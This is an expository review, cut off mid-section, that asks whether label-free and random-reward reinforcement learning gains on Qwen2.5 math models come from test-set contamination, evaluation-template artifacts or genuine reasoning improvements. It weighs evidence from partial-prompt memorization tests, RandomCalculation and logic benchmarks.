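# Data contamination as an explanation for label-free reinforcement learning gains on Qwen models

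## The gains reported on Qwen2.5 and the contamination argument

Data contamination is the presence of test problems, with or without their answers, in a model's training data. A model that has seen a test can score well by recall, and its score then overstates how well it solves new problems. In 2025 contamination became central to a dispute over Qwen2.5, a family of language models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024 with freely downloadable weights. Several research groups had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved sharply at mathematics after reinforcement learning that did not use correct answers. One group reported similar gains with random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during its original training, and that the new training only helped it recall memorized answers.

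### How the training works

Most of the experiments at issue start from a base model, usually Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has seven billion parameters and extra pretraining in mathematics. A base model is a neural network that has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. It continues the text it is given. It has not been trained to follow instructions or prepared for a chat template, the fixed dialogue markup that chatbot software places around a question. Further training on instructions and replies in that markup produces an "instruct" model.

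In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training problems have known answers, so a program can do the grading. The model writes out a solution, and the program compares only the final answer, not the reasoning, with the known correct one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) to turn rewards into changes in the model. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem and scores each against the others. If it samples four and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the first answer an "advantage" of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the first answer more probable and the tokens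 of the other three less probable, in proportion to those numbers. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

If a coin flip replaces the checker and lands on two heads and two tails, the four answers get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, regardless of which are correct. When a good model gets most answers right, most of the answers that GRPO makes less likely are right too. Averaged over many problems, the model should learn nothing from coin flips, which is why the results with random rewards surprised people.

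### Rewards with and without an answer key

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers without access to the correct ones. The term covers methods with quite different rewards, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as the same.

| Reward | What earns it | Uses the answer key? | Information about correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | Yes | Full |
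| Majority vote | Matching the model's own most frequent answer | No | Some |
| Confidence, low entropy | High certainty in the model's own output | No | Some |
| Format | Putting any answer in the expected box | No | None directly |
| Random | Luck | No | None |
| Incorrect label | Matching a particular wrong answer | Only to find the wrong answers | Opposed to correctness |

Majority vote and confidence are self-generated rewards, which the training program computes from the model's own outputs. They can carry information about correctness. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem in 40% of its attempts and scatters the other 60% over many different mistakes, its most frequent answer is the right one, and a reward for agreeing with that answer favors the same attempts as an answer key would. On problems where the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the same reward reinforces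 the mistake. Format, random and incorrect-label rewards are spurious rewards, meaning that they are unrelated or opposed to correctness.

Three methods that derive the reward from the model's own outputs drew attention in the spring of 2025. Test-time RL, by Zuo and colleagues, trains a model on the test questions without their answers and uses the model's current majority answer as the label. Zhao and colleagues rewarded self-certainty, a measure of how sure the model is of what it writes. Entropy minimization, which Prabhudesai and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues each tried, rewards a model for concentrating its probability on few continuations. In their survey of this work, Wu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made large gains, sometimes matching those from training on correct answers, but that the gains did not carry over to Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute for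 AI's OLMo models.

### The results with spurious rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison of rewards in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers to each problem, and changed only the reward between runs. For the majority-vote reward, they labelled each problem with the model's most common answer among 64 sampled before training. For the incorrect-label reward, they kept only the problems on which that majority was wrong and rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. The format reward went to any response with something inside \boxed{}, the LaTeX command that conventionally marks a final answer. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that was public before Alibaba trained Qwen2.5.

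The untrained model scored 49.4%. Correct-answer rewards added 29.1 points, majority vote 27.1, incorrect labels 24.1, random rewards 21.4 and the format reward 13.8. Random rewards still added 15 to 20 points when the probability of a reward was changed from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, though the speed of improvement varied. With the probability at zero, the model did not change, which follows from how GRPO calculates its updates.

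All five of these gains come from the first version of the paper, of June 2025. The abstract of the February 2026 revision repeats only the figures for random and correct-answer rewards, as does the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, had earlier reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 19.8 for format rewards in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects on 27 May 2025. The order of the two rewards therefore reversed within weeks. It also depends on when training stops. In the June paper's breakdown of results at step 150, the format-trained model scores 71.4% and the randomly rewarded one 65.0%, but by step 300 the gains put them at 63.2% and 70.8%. I would not rely on differences of a few points between spurious rewards.

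The pattern did not extend to other families. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with correct-answer, majority-vote, format and incorrect-label rewards. Random rewards also raised the score of the larger, Qwen2.5-7B, though smaller models were generally less likely to benefit from them. Both OLMo models stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and made significant gains only with correct answers, and the Llama models gained little or got worse. Test-time RL, which uses a self-generated reward, also worked consistently on Qwen but, with few exceptions, not on other models. Lambert was more cautious about this, writing that majority vote may be a valid method for models such as Llama, depending on how reliable the model's answers already are.

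### How much of the gain needs explaining

The starting score of 49.4%, from which the gain is measured, is open to question. Wu and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and found that it scored 50.6% with the official chat template and 72.2% without it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0% with the template and 67.6% without it. The instruct versions, which were trained with the template, scored almost the same either way (82.2% and 83.6% for the mathematical one). The template therefore lowers the score of the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B by more than 21 points, about as much as random rewards add.

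Shao and colleagues used the official Qwen2.5-Math system prompt, and their starting score of 49.4% is close to the score Wu and colleagues got with the template. Training on random rewards for 300 steps added 21.4 points, for a total of 70.8%. By this calculation, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained model does without the template (72.2%). Training with majority-vote rewards reached 76.5% and training with correct-answer rewards reached 78.5%, both above the untrained model's best score.

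Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) had raised the same problem in May, in an essay titled *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. They compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards, with Alibaba's own figures and with a standardized re-evaluation. In most of the papers the starting score was too low, and in several the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly measured. They attributed the low scores to factors such as answer parsing, sampling temperature, limits on output length and the lack of worked examples in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B before RL training, they cite a MATH-500 score of 64.3%, and two other papers report 64.8% and 63.6%.

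The choice of baseline changes the result considerably. The table shows the sum of each gain from June 2025 and 49.4%, alongside the two higher starting scores for comparison.

| Reward | Reported gain | Final score | Against 64.3% | Against 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | +13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 | −9.0 |
| Random | +21.4 | 70.8% | +6.5 | −1.4 |
| Incorrect label | +24.1 | 73.5% | +9.2 | +1.3 |
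| Majority vote | +27.1 | 76.5% | +12.2 | +4.3 |
| Correct answer | +29.1 | 78.5% | +14.2 | +6.3 |

These comparisons call for some caution because they mix measurements from different laboratories, whose evaluation settings may differ. The 72.2% comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable token. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem and averaged the results, the score without the template was 68.5%, which is 2.3 points below the score with random rewards. With 500 problems, a score near 72% has a standard error of about two points. The incorrect-label reward's 1.3-point lead over 72.2% is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, and even majority vote's 4.3-point lead is modest.

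A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong made the more basic objection that a better evaluation might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, and leave the gain from training unchanged. Chandak and colleagues answered that they could not check because, to their knowledge, the papers' trained models had not been released. They claimed only that if a change of settings raises accuracy as much as training does, the gain from training is poor evidence of better reasoning. The instruct models give some reason to doubt the objection. They are already used to the template, and removing it adds very little to their accuracy. A base model trained with it for 300 steps is probably in a similar position, but only a test of the trained models without the template would settle the question.

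Some of the reported gain may come from where the model writes its answer. Evaluation programs often read only the text inside \boxed{}, so a model that learns to use the box scores higher with the same answers. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect by scoring the same outputs with extraction programs from public code and with a program that also reads answers in the running text. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain from RL was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the more tolerant one. Format accounted for 82% of the apparent gain over four pairs of models, mostly Qwen2.5, but only about 2% for a larger model with 32 billion parameters.

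On MATH-500 and a second mathematics test, by contrast, 96% to 97% of the outputs with a readable answer already had it in a box, before and after RL, and programs that read the last box showed a format gain close to zero. Lyu studied models trained on correct answers, so the finding does not transfer directly to label-free training. The finding also excludes responses with no readable answer, such as those that run on until the length limit. Still, it makes the simplest version of the format explanation unlikely for MATH-500. The template probably harms the base model's responses in other ways besides removing the box around the answer.

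### The argument in three premises

Wu and colleagues accept that much of the apparent gain is adaptation to the template. They read the return to the 72.2% level as a sign of "memory recall rather than genuine mathematical generalization." That reading needs further support, since unfamiliar markup could just as well disturb a model that works its answers out. Their case for it comes down to three premises:

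1. The test problems were in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Given the first part of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can often write out the rest word for word.
2. Rewards without information about correctness stop helping on problems the model cannot have seen. The evidence is RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated by computer.
3. Training with such rewards therefore retrieves stored answers. The proposed cause is clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can profit from changing a token's probability, which would favor tokens that are already very probable.

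If all three premises hold, a gain on MATH-500 from spurious rewards is not evidence about reasoning. The third is the hardest to establish, and it does not follow from the other two. Even if all of MATH-500 was in a model's training data, its 21-point gain might come from something else it learned, such as how to handle the template.

Wu and colleagues set out to exclude "Strong Math Capacity," the rival hypothesis that Qwen2.5 is better at mathematics than Llama, so even noisy updates bring out an ability that is already there. If this were true, they argue, spurious rewards should also help on a clean benchmark such as RandomCalculation. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement there, and they concluded that this ruled out strong capacity and directly implied contamination. That inference works only if there are no other explanations, but Shao and colleagues propose one. They think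 the training amplifies a tendency to reason in Python code, which Qwen2.5-Math acquired in pretraining and which correlates with correct answers.

The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. By 2026 Shao and colleagues were also writing that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements." They still disagree about whether the training brings out remembered answers or a useful way of working. Wu and colleagues trained with correct, random, inverted and incorrect-label rewards, but not with majority vote or confidence, the rewards that most label-free methods use. Applying the contamination argument to those methods is therefore an extrapolation.

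## Had Qwen2.5 seen the test problems?

Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's training text, so outsiders cannot search it for MATH-500. Wu and colleagues instead looked for traces of the problems in the models' behavior. A model that can continue a problem word for word from its opening has probably seen that problem before.

### How the partial-prompt tests work

Wu and colleagues cut each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length. They give the model the fragment as plain text, without the chat template that lowers the base models' scores, and the model continues it by greedy decoding. They then score the continuation in two ways.

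The completion rate measures how well the model reproduces the wording of the problem. An exact match requires the model to write the missing part word for word. ROUGE-L is more lenient and measures the longest sequence of words that the model's continuation and the true ending share in the same order, even if other words stand between them. Answer accuracy ignores the wording and measures how often the continuation contains the correct answer to the original problem.

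One MATH-500 problem asks how many positive integers n > 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, worked through a solution and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B turned the same fragment into a different question, a multiple-choice item about divisors, and answered 16.

Nothing in the fragment points to 2^24, so Qwen2.5-7B is very unlikely to have guessed it. The example is therefore good evidence that the model has memorized the problem's text. It is hardly any evidence that the model has memorized the answer, because a model that can do school mathematics could work out the answer, 7, from the restored question. The number 2^24 is a perfect nth power exactly when n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1 (2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24).

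### How much of the text the models could restore

The table gives the share of problems that each base model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and the table covers 83 AMC problems and 30 AIME problems per year. The version of LiveMathBench used here has 100 problems and dates from May 2025. Both it and AIME 2025 appeared after Qwen2.5.

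| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 42.2% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 33.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The most telling result is that both Qwen models can complete older competition problems but no newer ones. Given only 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completes 39.2% of the problems in MATH-500. A problem's age alone does not explain this, since the same model completes only one of the 272 problems in MinervaMath, a 2022 set of university-level questions.

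Llama is a reasonable control here, because reciting a text takes no mathematical ability. Meta's overlap analysis in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also found little sign that its models benefit from having seen MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. At the threshold Meta used for its main estimate, 1% of MATH counts as contaminated and the estimated benefit is about zero. Looser thresholds flag much more of MATH, but Meta still found no benefit.

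*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that researchers often do not regard a completed prompt as definitive evidence of contamination. One reason is that some endings are predictable. AIME problems often close with a request to find m + n, which a model that knows the style can supply for a problem it has never seen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) measures how often such false positives occur. With 80% of the problem in the prompt, exact matching flags 8.6% of recent AIME problems, and 6.2% of those from AIME 2026, which is newer than every model in the study. With 60% in the prompt, lenient ROUGE thresholds still flag up to 6.7%.

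The same error appears in Wu and colleagues' own figures. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B "completes" 16.7% of AIME 2025, or five problems that it cannot have seen in pretraining, and Llama3.1-8B completes three. The scores at 80% should therefore be given less weight, while exact matches at 60% look much more reliable. ROUGE-L scores can also be fairly high when a model completes no problems. At 60%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 32.8 on LiveMathBench without completing any problem, compared with 78.1 on MATH-500.

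The test can also miss contamination. Wu and colleagues ran it on Qwen3, the next generation of the family, and found the same pattern in the base models. Given 60% of a problem's text, the versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters complete 21.8%, 32.0% and 43.6% of MATH-500, and none of them completes anything from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. At the same three sizes, the versions that Alibaba trained further for use as assistants complete only 5.2%, 5.8% and 7.4% of MATH-500. These versions were presumably pretrained on the same problems, but the later training changed how they respond to an unfinished question.

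*How Much Is Left Matters* reports a similar case. The test flags the Qwen2.5-Math base models heavily, but the R1-Distill models that DeepSeek fine-tuned from them show almost no recall. The study also compares the test's results for Olmo 3, a later OLMo model, with open training corpora. The problems flagged for Olmo 3 are not systematically the ones that occur in those corpora, which is a serious objection to using the test to decide whether a model has seen a particular problem.

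The objection is weaker against a comparison of whole benchmarks across model families. When the study calibrates Qwen2.5's results against those of other families, a signal specific to Qwen2.5 remains and is stable across prefix lengths. The study criticizes how researchers run and score the test but does not dispute that Qwen2.5 is contaminated.

### What the developers filtered out

Alibaba's researchers tried to keep test problems out of the training data. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that removes a training text if it shares a run of 13 consecutive tokens with a test problem and the longest common subsequence of the two makes up more than 60% of the length. For the pretraining data, the researchers name GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and MATH as examples of the tests they filtered against. For the later training stages,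 they name all the tests on which they report results, including AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It is therefore unclear whether they screened the pretraining data for AIME and AMC problems.

MATH is more puzzling, since the filter should have caught it. Very short problems escape any rule that needs 13 matching tokens. The 60% condition also makes the filter remove less than the 13-token rule alone would, although Yang and colleagues present it as a way to reduce false negatives. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have been trained on the problems before its mathematical pretraining began, because it starts from the weights of the general Qwen2.5-7B. Without the data, these explanations are only conjecture.

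The test problems could certainly have entered the training data in many ways. The mathematical corpus contains more than a trillion tokens from web pages, exam questions, books and code repositories. It also includes question-and-answer pairs that an earlier Qwen model extracted from the collected material, refined or generated. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the 18 trillion tokens used to train the general models included Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This fits the finding that Qwen2.5-7B also recalls MATH-500, though less of it than the model with extra mathematical pretraining.

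Yang and colleagues also report that a significant proportion of MATH's official training problems closely resemble its test problems. In one pair, both problems ask for the remainder when 1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 10 is divided by a number, which is 8 in the training set and 9 in the test set. In another, a girl doubles the amount she puts into her bank each day, and the question is on what day of the week the total first exceeds $2 in one version and $5 in the other. The developers removed such training problems. If some remained elsewhere on the web, a model could complete a test problem after seeing only its near-duplicate, provided that the prompt includes the number that differs. Otherwise, the model would write the number from the near-duplicate and fail the exact match. Near-duplicates could thus account for some of the 54.6%, but hardly for most of it.

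The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), which covers the generation before Qwen2.5, states that 31.7% of MATH test problems share a run of 13 tokens with the training data. The Qwen developers consider most of the matches across their benchmarks false positives, caused by common expressions in mathematics and code. They also report that removing the overlapping problems does not lower the scores much. The 7B instruct model, for example, gets 52.9% on all of MATH and 57.6% on the problems without overlap.

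That comparison is weaker than it looks. The two scores imply that the model solved only about 43% of the overlapping problems, so those problems were probably harder, which could hide any help from memory in the totals. Longer problems, for instance, offer more chances for a 13-token match and may also be more difficult. The analysis also concerns Qwen2, which was pretrained on less than half as much data as Qwen2.5.

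Searches of public web data find far less of MATH-500 than Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text and counted a problem as present if at least 80% of its 50-character pieces occurred there. Depending on the corpus, they found between 0.6% and 7.8% of MATH-500. They found none of AIME 2024 in the two older corpora, and three of its 30 problems in a crawl from January 2025. These rates are probably too low for mathematics, because the search requires identical characters and the same formula can be typed in many ways. Qwen2.5 may also have learned the problems from sources outside such crawls. Wu and colleagues suspect GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions.

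### Remembered text and remembered answers

The contamination argument holds that random rewards bring back memorized answers, so it requires the model to have stored the answers and not just the wording of the problems. Wu and colleagues' main evidence for this is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answers 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B.

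The contrast with Llama is much less impressive than it sounds. Llama3.1-8B answers only 1.6% of the problems correctly when given them in full in the same setting, so its accuracy could hardly fall when the prompt was shortened. The setting partly explains this low score, since Yang and colleagues report 20.3% for the same model on MATH when the prompt includes four worked examples. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer control because it can solve some of the problems. The table shows answer accuracy on MATH-500 by the share of the problem in the prompt.

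| Model | Complete problem | 80% | 60% | 40% | Score at 60% relative to complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 63.8% | 53.6% | 41.2% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 49.6% | 30.8% | 18.4% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 53.8% | 31.8% | 16.0% | 38% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 7.4% | 34% |

Llama3.1-8B-Instruct keeps about a third of its score when 40% of the problem is missing. Some problems evidently reveal enough in their first part for a solver to guess the question, or have answers that are easy to guess by chance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps three quarters of its score, but its instruct version keeps hardly more than Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Instruction training seems to hide recall in this measure as it does in text completion, so an instruct model is an imperfect control for a base model. A base model that is good at mathematics and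 has never seen MATH-500 would be a better control.

Accuracy on LiveMathBench does not help much either. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 7% of the problems when given the full text and 2% when given only the first 60%, but any model that finds the test too hard could show a drop that small. Its failure to complete the text of any of the LiveMathBench problems is evidence that it had not seen them, because a model can recite a problem that it cannot solve.

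Even the high score on MATH-500 does not require memorized answers. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B recalled the text of 54.6% of the problems and solved them at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would earn about 39 of the 53.6 points. The remaining 14 could come from completions that are nearly right but fail the exact match, problems that can be guessed from their first part, or memorized answers. The totals are consistent with any of these explanations.

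On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite the text of many more problems than it can answer. Given 80% of the text, it completes 17 of the 30 problems (56.7%). Some of those endings will have been predictable, but even so the total is well above the four problems it answers correctly (13.3%). It gets four right whether it is given 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the text.

The constant score also suggests that the few problems the model does answer are ones it has memorized well, because a solver working from the prompt alone should do worse as the prompt shrinks. One of Wu and colleagues' examples asks for the number of triples of nonnegative integers that add up to 300 and satisfy a second equation. Given the first 40% of the problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the rest, wrote a Python program to search through the possible values, and then wrote the program's supposed output, 601. The program was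 never run, and its search would cover some 45,000 combinations, far too many to work through in the text, yet 601 is correct. A short proof that one of the three numbers must be 100 also leads to the count, but the model did not give it, so recall is the most natural explanation. In a MATH-500 example, by contrast, the same model simplified an expression to 2ab and counted its eight divisors in steps that a reader can follow, so it did not need a stored answer.

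Wu and colleagues suggested, plausibly, from such unexecuted programs that the training data included problems with detailed solutions. Of the entries that Xu and colleagues found across all their benchmarks, 58% to 83%, depending on the corpus, had the question and answer together in the benchmark's own format, and 11% to 30% lacked the answer. However, most of those entries come from tests outside mathematics, so the proportions may differ for MATH-500.

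The premise that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems therefore holds for MATH-500 and AMC, where the models can reproduce the wording of a large share of the problems, and for a smaller part of AIME 2024. The tests show no sign of this for AIME 2025, LiveMathBench or MinervaMath. They support recall of answers in individual cases but do not show how common it is. Having seen a problem's text may also make the problem easier for a model to solve, so a gain on MATH-500 after training with random rewards could come from that familiarity as well as from a stored answer.

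## Do the gains disappear on problems the model cannot have seen?

If spurious rewards only make the model recall memorized answers, they should not help with problems new to it. Wu and colleagues tested this by generating their own problems, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on some of them and testing it on the rest.

### How RandomCalculation works

RandomCalculation is a collection of arithmetic expressions. The building blocks are the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. A program joins two blocks with a randomly chosen addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to make a one-step problem. It then joins shorter expressions in the same way to make longer ones, up to 20 steps. Each length has its own set of 1,000 problems. One of the five-step problems is:

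45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is 8586.00036544592. The fractions and powers are building blocks, so only the five operations between them count as steps.

Qwen2.5 must have seen many of the possible one-step problems, such as sums of two small numbers. But it cannot have memorized the five-step problems, since six whole numbers and five operations already allow about 10^15 expressions.

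Answers with this many decimals do not suit the usual reward of 1 or 0, because the model would almost never earn a 1. For the correct-answer runs, Wu and colleagues therefore used a graded reward:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first penalty depends on the absolute error and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the answer is off by 1 or more. The second depends on the error relative to the size of the correct answer.

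Suppose the correct answer is 8586 and the model writes 8500. The error of 86 draws the full first penalty of 0.5. The relative error is about 1%, so the second penalty is only 0.005, and the reward is about 0.495. An average reward near 0.5 could therefore come from a model that solves half the problems and fails badly on the rest, or from one that solves none but is always within about 1%. The published training curves show this reward, so they measure how close the answers are rather than how many problems the model solves.

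### What happened in training

Wu and colleagues trained on the 5-step and 10-step sets separately, with 700 problems for training and 300 for validation. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed Max@16, the highest reward among 16 answers per problem sampled from the untrained model. Max@16 is a demanding reference level because selecting the best answer requires knowing the correct one, and the trained model passed it without any such selection.

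Random rewards made training unstable. With random rewards or rewards for a wrong majority answer, the model either stayed at its starting level or made small, unsteady gains. These gains faded as the problems grew from 5 to 10 steps, and Wu and colleagues attribute them to the model learning the answer format. Inverted rewards, which are highest for the worst answers, made performance collapse. The collapse is little evidence for or against memorization, because any model that learns from its rewards should get worse when they favor mistakes.

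Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not exceed its own Max@16 even with correct rewards, and spurious rewards lowered its performance below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore seems to be better at learning arithmetic, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge, but they deny that this strength explains its gains on MATH-500.

### What else changed besides novelty

The RandomCalculation runs differ from the MATH-500 runs in the novelty of the problems, but also in the training problems, the skill required, the difficulty, the measure of success and the reward for correct answers. Any of these other differences could have removed the gain from random rewards.

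Difficulty is a particular concern because the rival hypothesis, that the gains come from strong mathematical ability, predicts gains only on clean problems that the model is already good at. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is good at MATH-500. On RandomCalculation, however, the Qwen2.5 models without the template do best on three-step problems and get worse as the number of steps increases. Getting an exact answer to a longer problem is virtually impossible.

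The choice of task may also hide the effect that Shao and colleagues propose, a shift toward reasoning in Python code. Writing a program can help a model organize its reasoning on a competition problem, even if nothing runs the program. For a long arithmetic expression, the program would only restate the problem, and the model would still have to do the decimal arithmetic in text.

New competition problems about as hard as MATH-500 would make a better test, especially if they were given to the same model that was trained on random rewards for the MATH-500 experiment, with no further training. Clean training data alone would not be enough, because a model trained on new problems can still recall old ones in a test. This limitation applies to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which infers that its training data does not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's because none of its datasets appear among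 that model's listed sources.

The AIME exams come closer to such a test, since AIME 2025 is newer than Qwen2.5 and has the same form as AIME 2024. Shao and colleagues found smaller gains from spurious rewards on the 2025 exam, which either contamination or a harder exam could explain. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, averaged over 16 attempts without the template, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scores 5.4% on AIME 2024 and 0.4% on AIME 2025, although the Llama base model shows no sign of having memorized the older exam. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores 12.3% and 10.4%. With 30 problems per exam, even Llama's gap is only about one and a half problems, so these scores cannot distinguish the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

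The largest gap in the RandomCalculation experiment is that it has no runs with majority-vote or confidence rewards. These rewards can carry information about correctness even on new problems, so they might help where random rewards fail.

### Gains on logic tasks without contamination

In *Mirage or Method?*, a separate group (Haoze Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested spurious and self-generated rewards outside mathematics. They argue that these rewards work when a model is already capable of a task, whether or not it has seen the test. They call this capability model-task alignment and measure it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of four, three of the six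 possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 0.5.

The experiments use Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper sorts the combinations of model and task into three groups:

- **Capable and probably contaminated:** Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.
- **Capable and clean:** both models on Operation and Counterfactual, two parts of the reasoning test KOR-Bench.
- **Not capable and clean:** Llama on mathematics, and both models on the remaining logic tasks, including the puzzle collection SynLogic.

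Operation questions require calculations with newly defined operators, and Counterfactual questions have premises that contradict the real world. Neither model exactly completed any question from these two parts of KOR-Bench, even when given 80% of the text. The benchmark also appeared in October 2024, after both models were released, which is stronger evidence that they had not seen it.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B after training with each reward. For the three logic columns, the model trained on SynLogic puzzles, so the KOR-Bench scores measure transfer to other tasks.

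| Reward | MATH-500 | Operation | Counterfactual | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 27.2% | 17.2% | 1.5% |
| Correct answer | 71.0% | 82.4% | 79.6% | 42.6% |
| Majority vote | 69.4% | 56.4% | 16.3% | 2.8% |
| Entropy minimization | 70.8% | 67.2% | 27.2% | 1.5% |
| Random | 57.5% | 53.6% | 30.8% | 10.2% |
| Incorrect label | 57.0% | 60.8% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Format | 55.3% | 37.2% | 21.6% | 1.5% |

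The Operation results contradict the second premise as stated. Random rewards nearly doubled the score on problems the model cannot have memorized. Self-generated rewards also helped, but they achieved a smaller share of the gain from correct-answer rewards than on MATH-500. For majority vote, that share was 53% on Operation and 95% on MATH-500.

The other two logic columns fit the theory less well. Qwen2.5-7B counts as capable on Counterfactual, yet majority vote slightly lowered its score there and entropy minimization added only 10 points, compared with 62 from rewards based on correct answers. On SynLogic, where the theory predicts failure, the self-generated rewards barely changed the score, but random rewards added 8.7 points. Haoze Wu and colleagues also give no pass@k cutoff for calling a model capable, which makes the theory harder to test on a new task.

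### How much of the Operation gain could be format?

Rewarding only the format added 10.0 points on Operation for Qwen2.5-7B, while random rewards added 26.4. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 60.4%, the format reward added 8.4 points and random rewards added 8.8. Scores on Operation move in steps of 0.4 points, so the difference between Llama's two gains is probably a single question. On these figures, better formatting could account for all of Llama's gain from random rewards but less than half of Qwen's.

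However, the format reward may not capture everything that Qwen gains by adapting to its prompt. Qwen's starting score of 40.8% on MATH-500 is close to what Mingqi Wu and colleagues measured with the chat template. Without the template, they measured 67.6%, well above the 57.5% that the model reached here after training on random rewards. If the prompt similarly lowered Qwen's starting score on Operation, much of the gain there could also be recovery. Testing the untrained model on Operation with a plain prompt would show how much.

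On Operation, rewarding wrong answers gave a higher score than majority vote (60.8% against 56.4%), which also suggests that something other than information about correctness affected the scores. One likely reason is that Qwen rarely solves the SynLogic puzzles it trained on. Its majority answers would then be mostly wrong, so majority vote would be little better than a spurious reward.

Test-time RL avoids this problem because it trains on the Operation questions themselves. *Mirage or Method?* reports that 30 steps of test-time RL raised Qwen2.5-7B from 27.2% to 55.6% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.4% to 83.6%. Before training, Llama's majority vote over 16 answers was correct on 73.6% of the questions, so its majority labels were quite informative. After training, Llama's accuracy with a single answer was higher than that majority-vote accuracy.

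The Llama result is the best evidence here that a self-generated reward can work without contamination. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained with a chat template, so recovery from unfamiliar markup is unlikely to explain its 23.2-point gain. That gain is also much larger than the 8.4 points from the format reward. However, test-time RL barely changed scores on SynLogic, where Llama stayed at 0.8% and Qwen rose only from 1.5% to 1.8%.

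### How reliable are gains from random rewards?

*Mirage or Method?* reports one score per model and reward in its reward comparison, with no range over repeated runs. A range matters most for random rewards, because which answers get reinforced depends on chance. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated random-reward training hundreds of times with different random seeds, mostly on 1,000 arithmetic word problems that they generated from templates (800 for training and 200 for testing).

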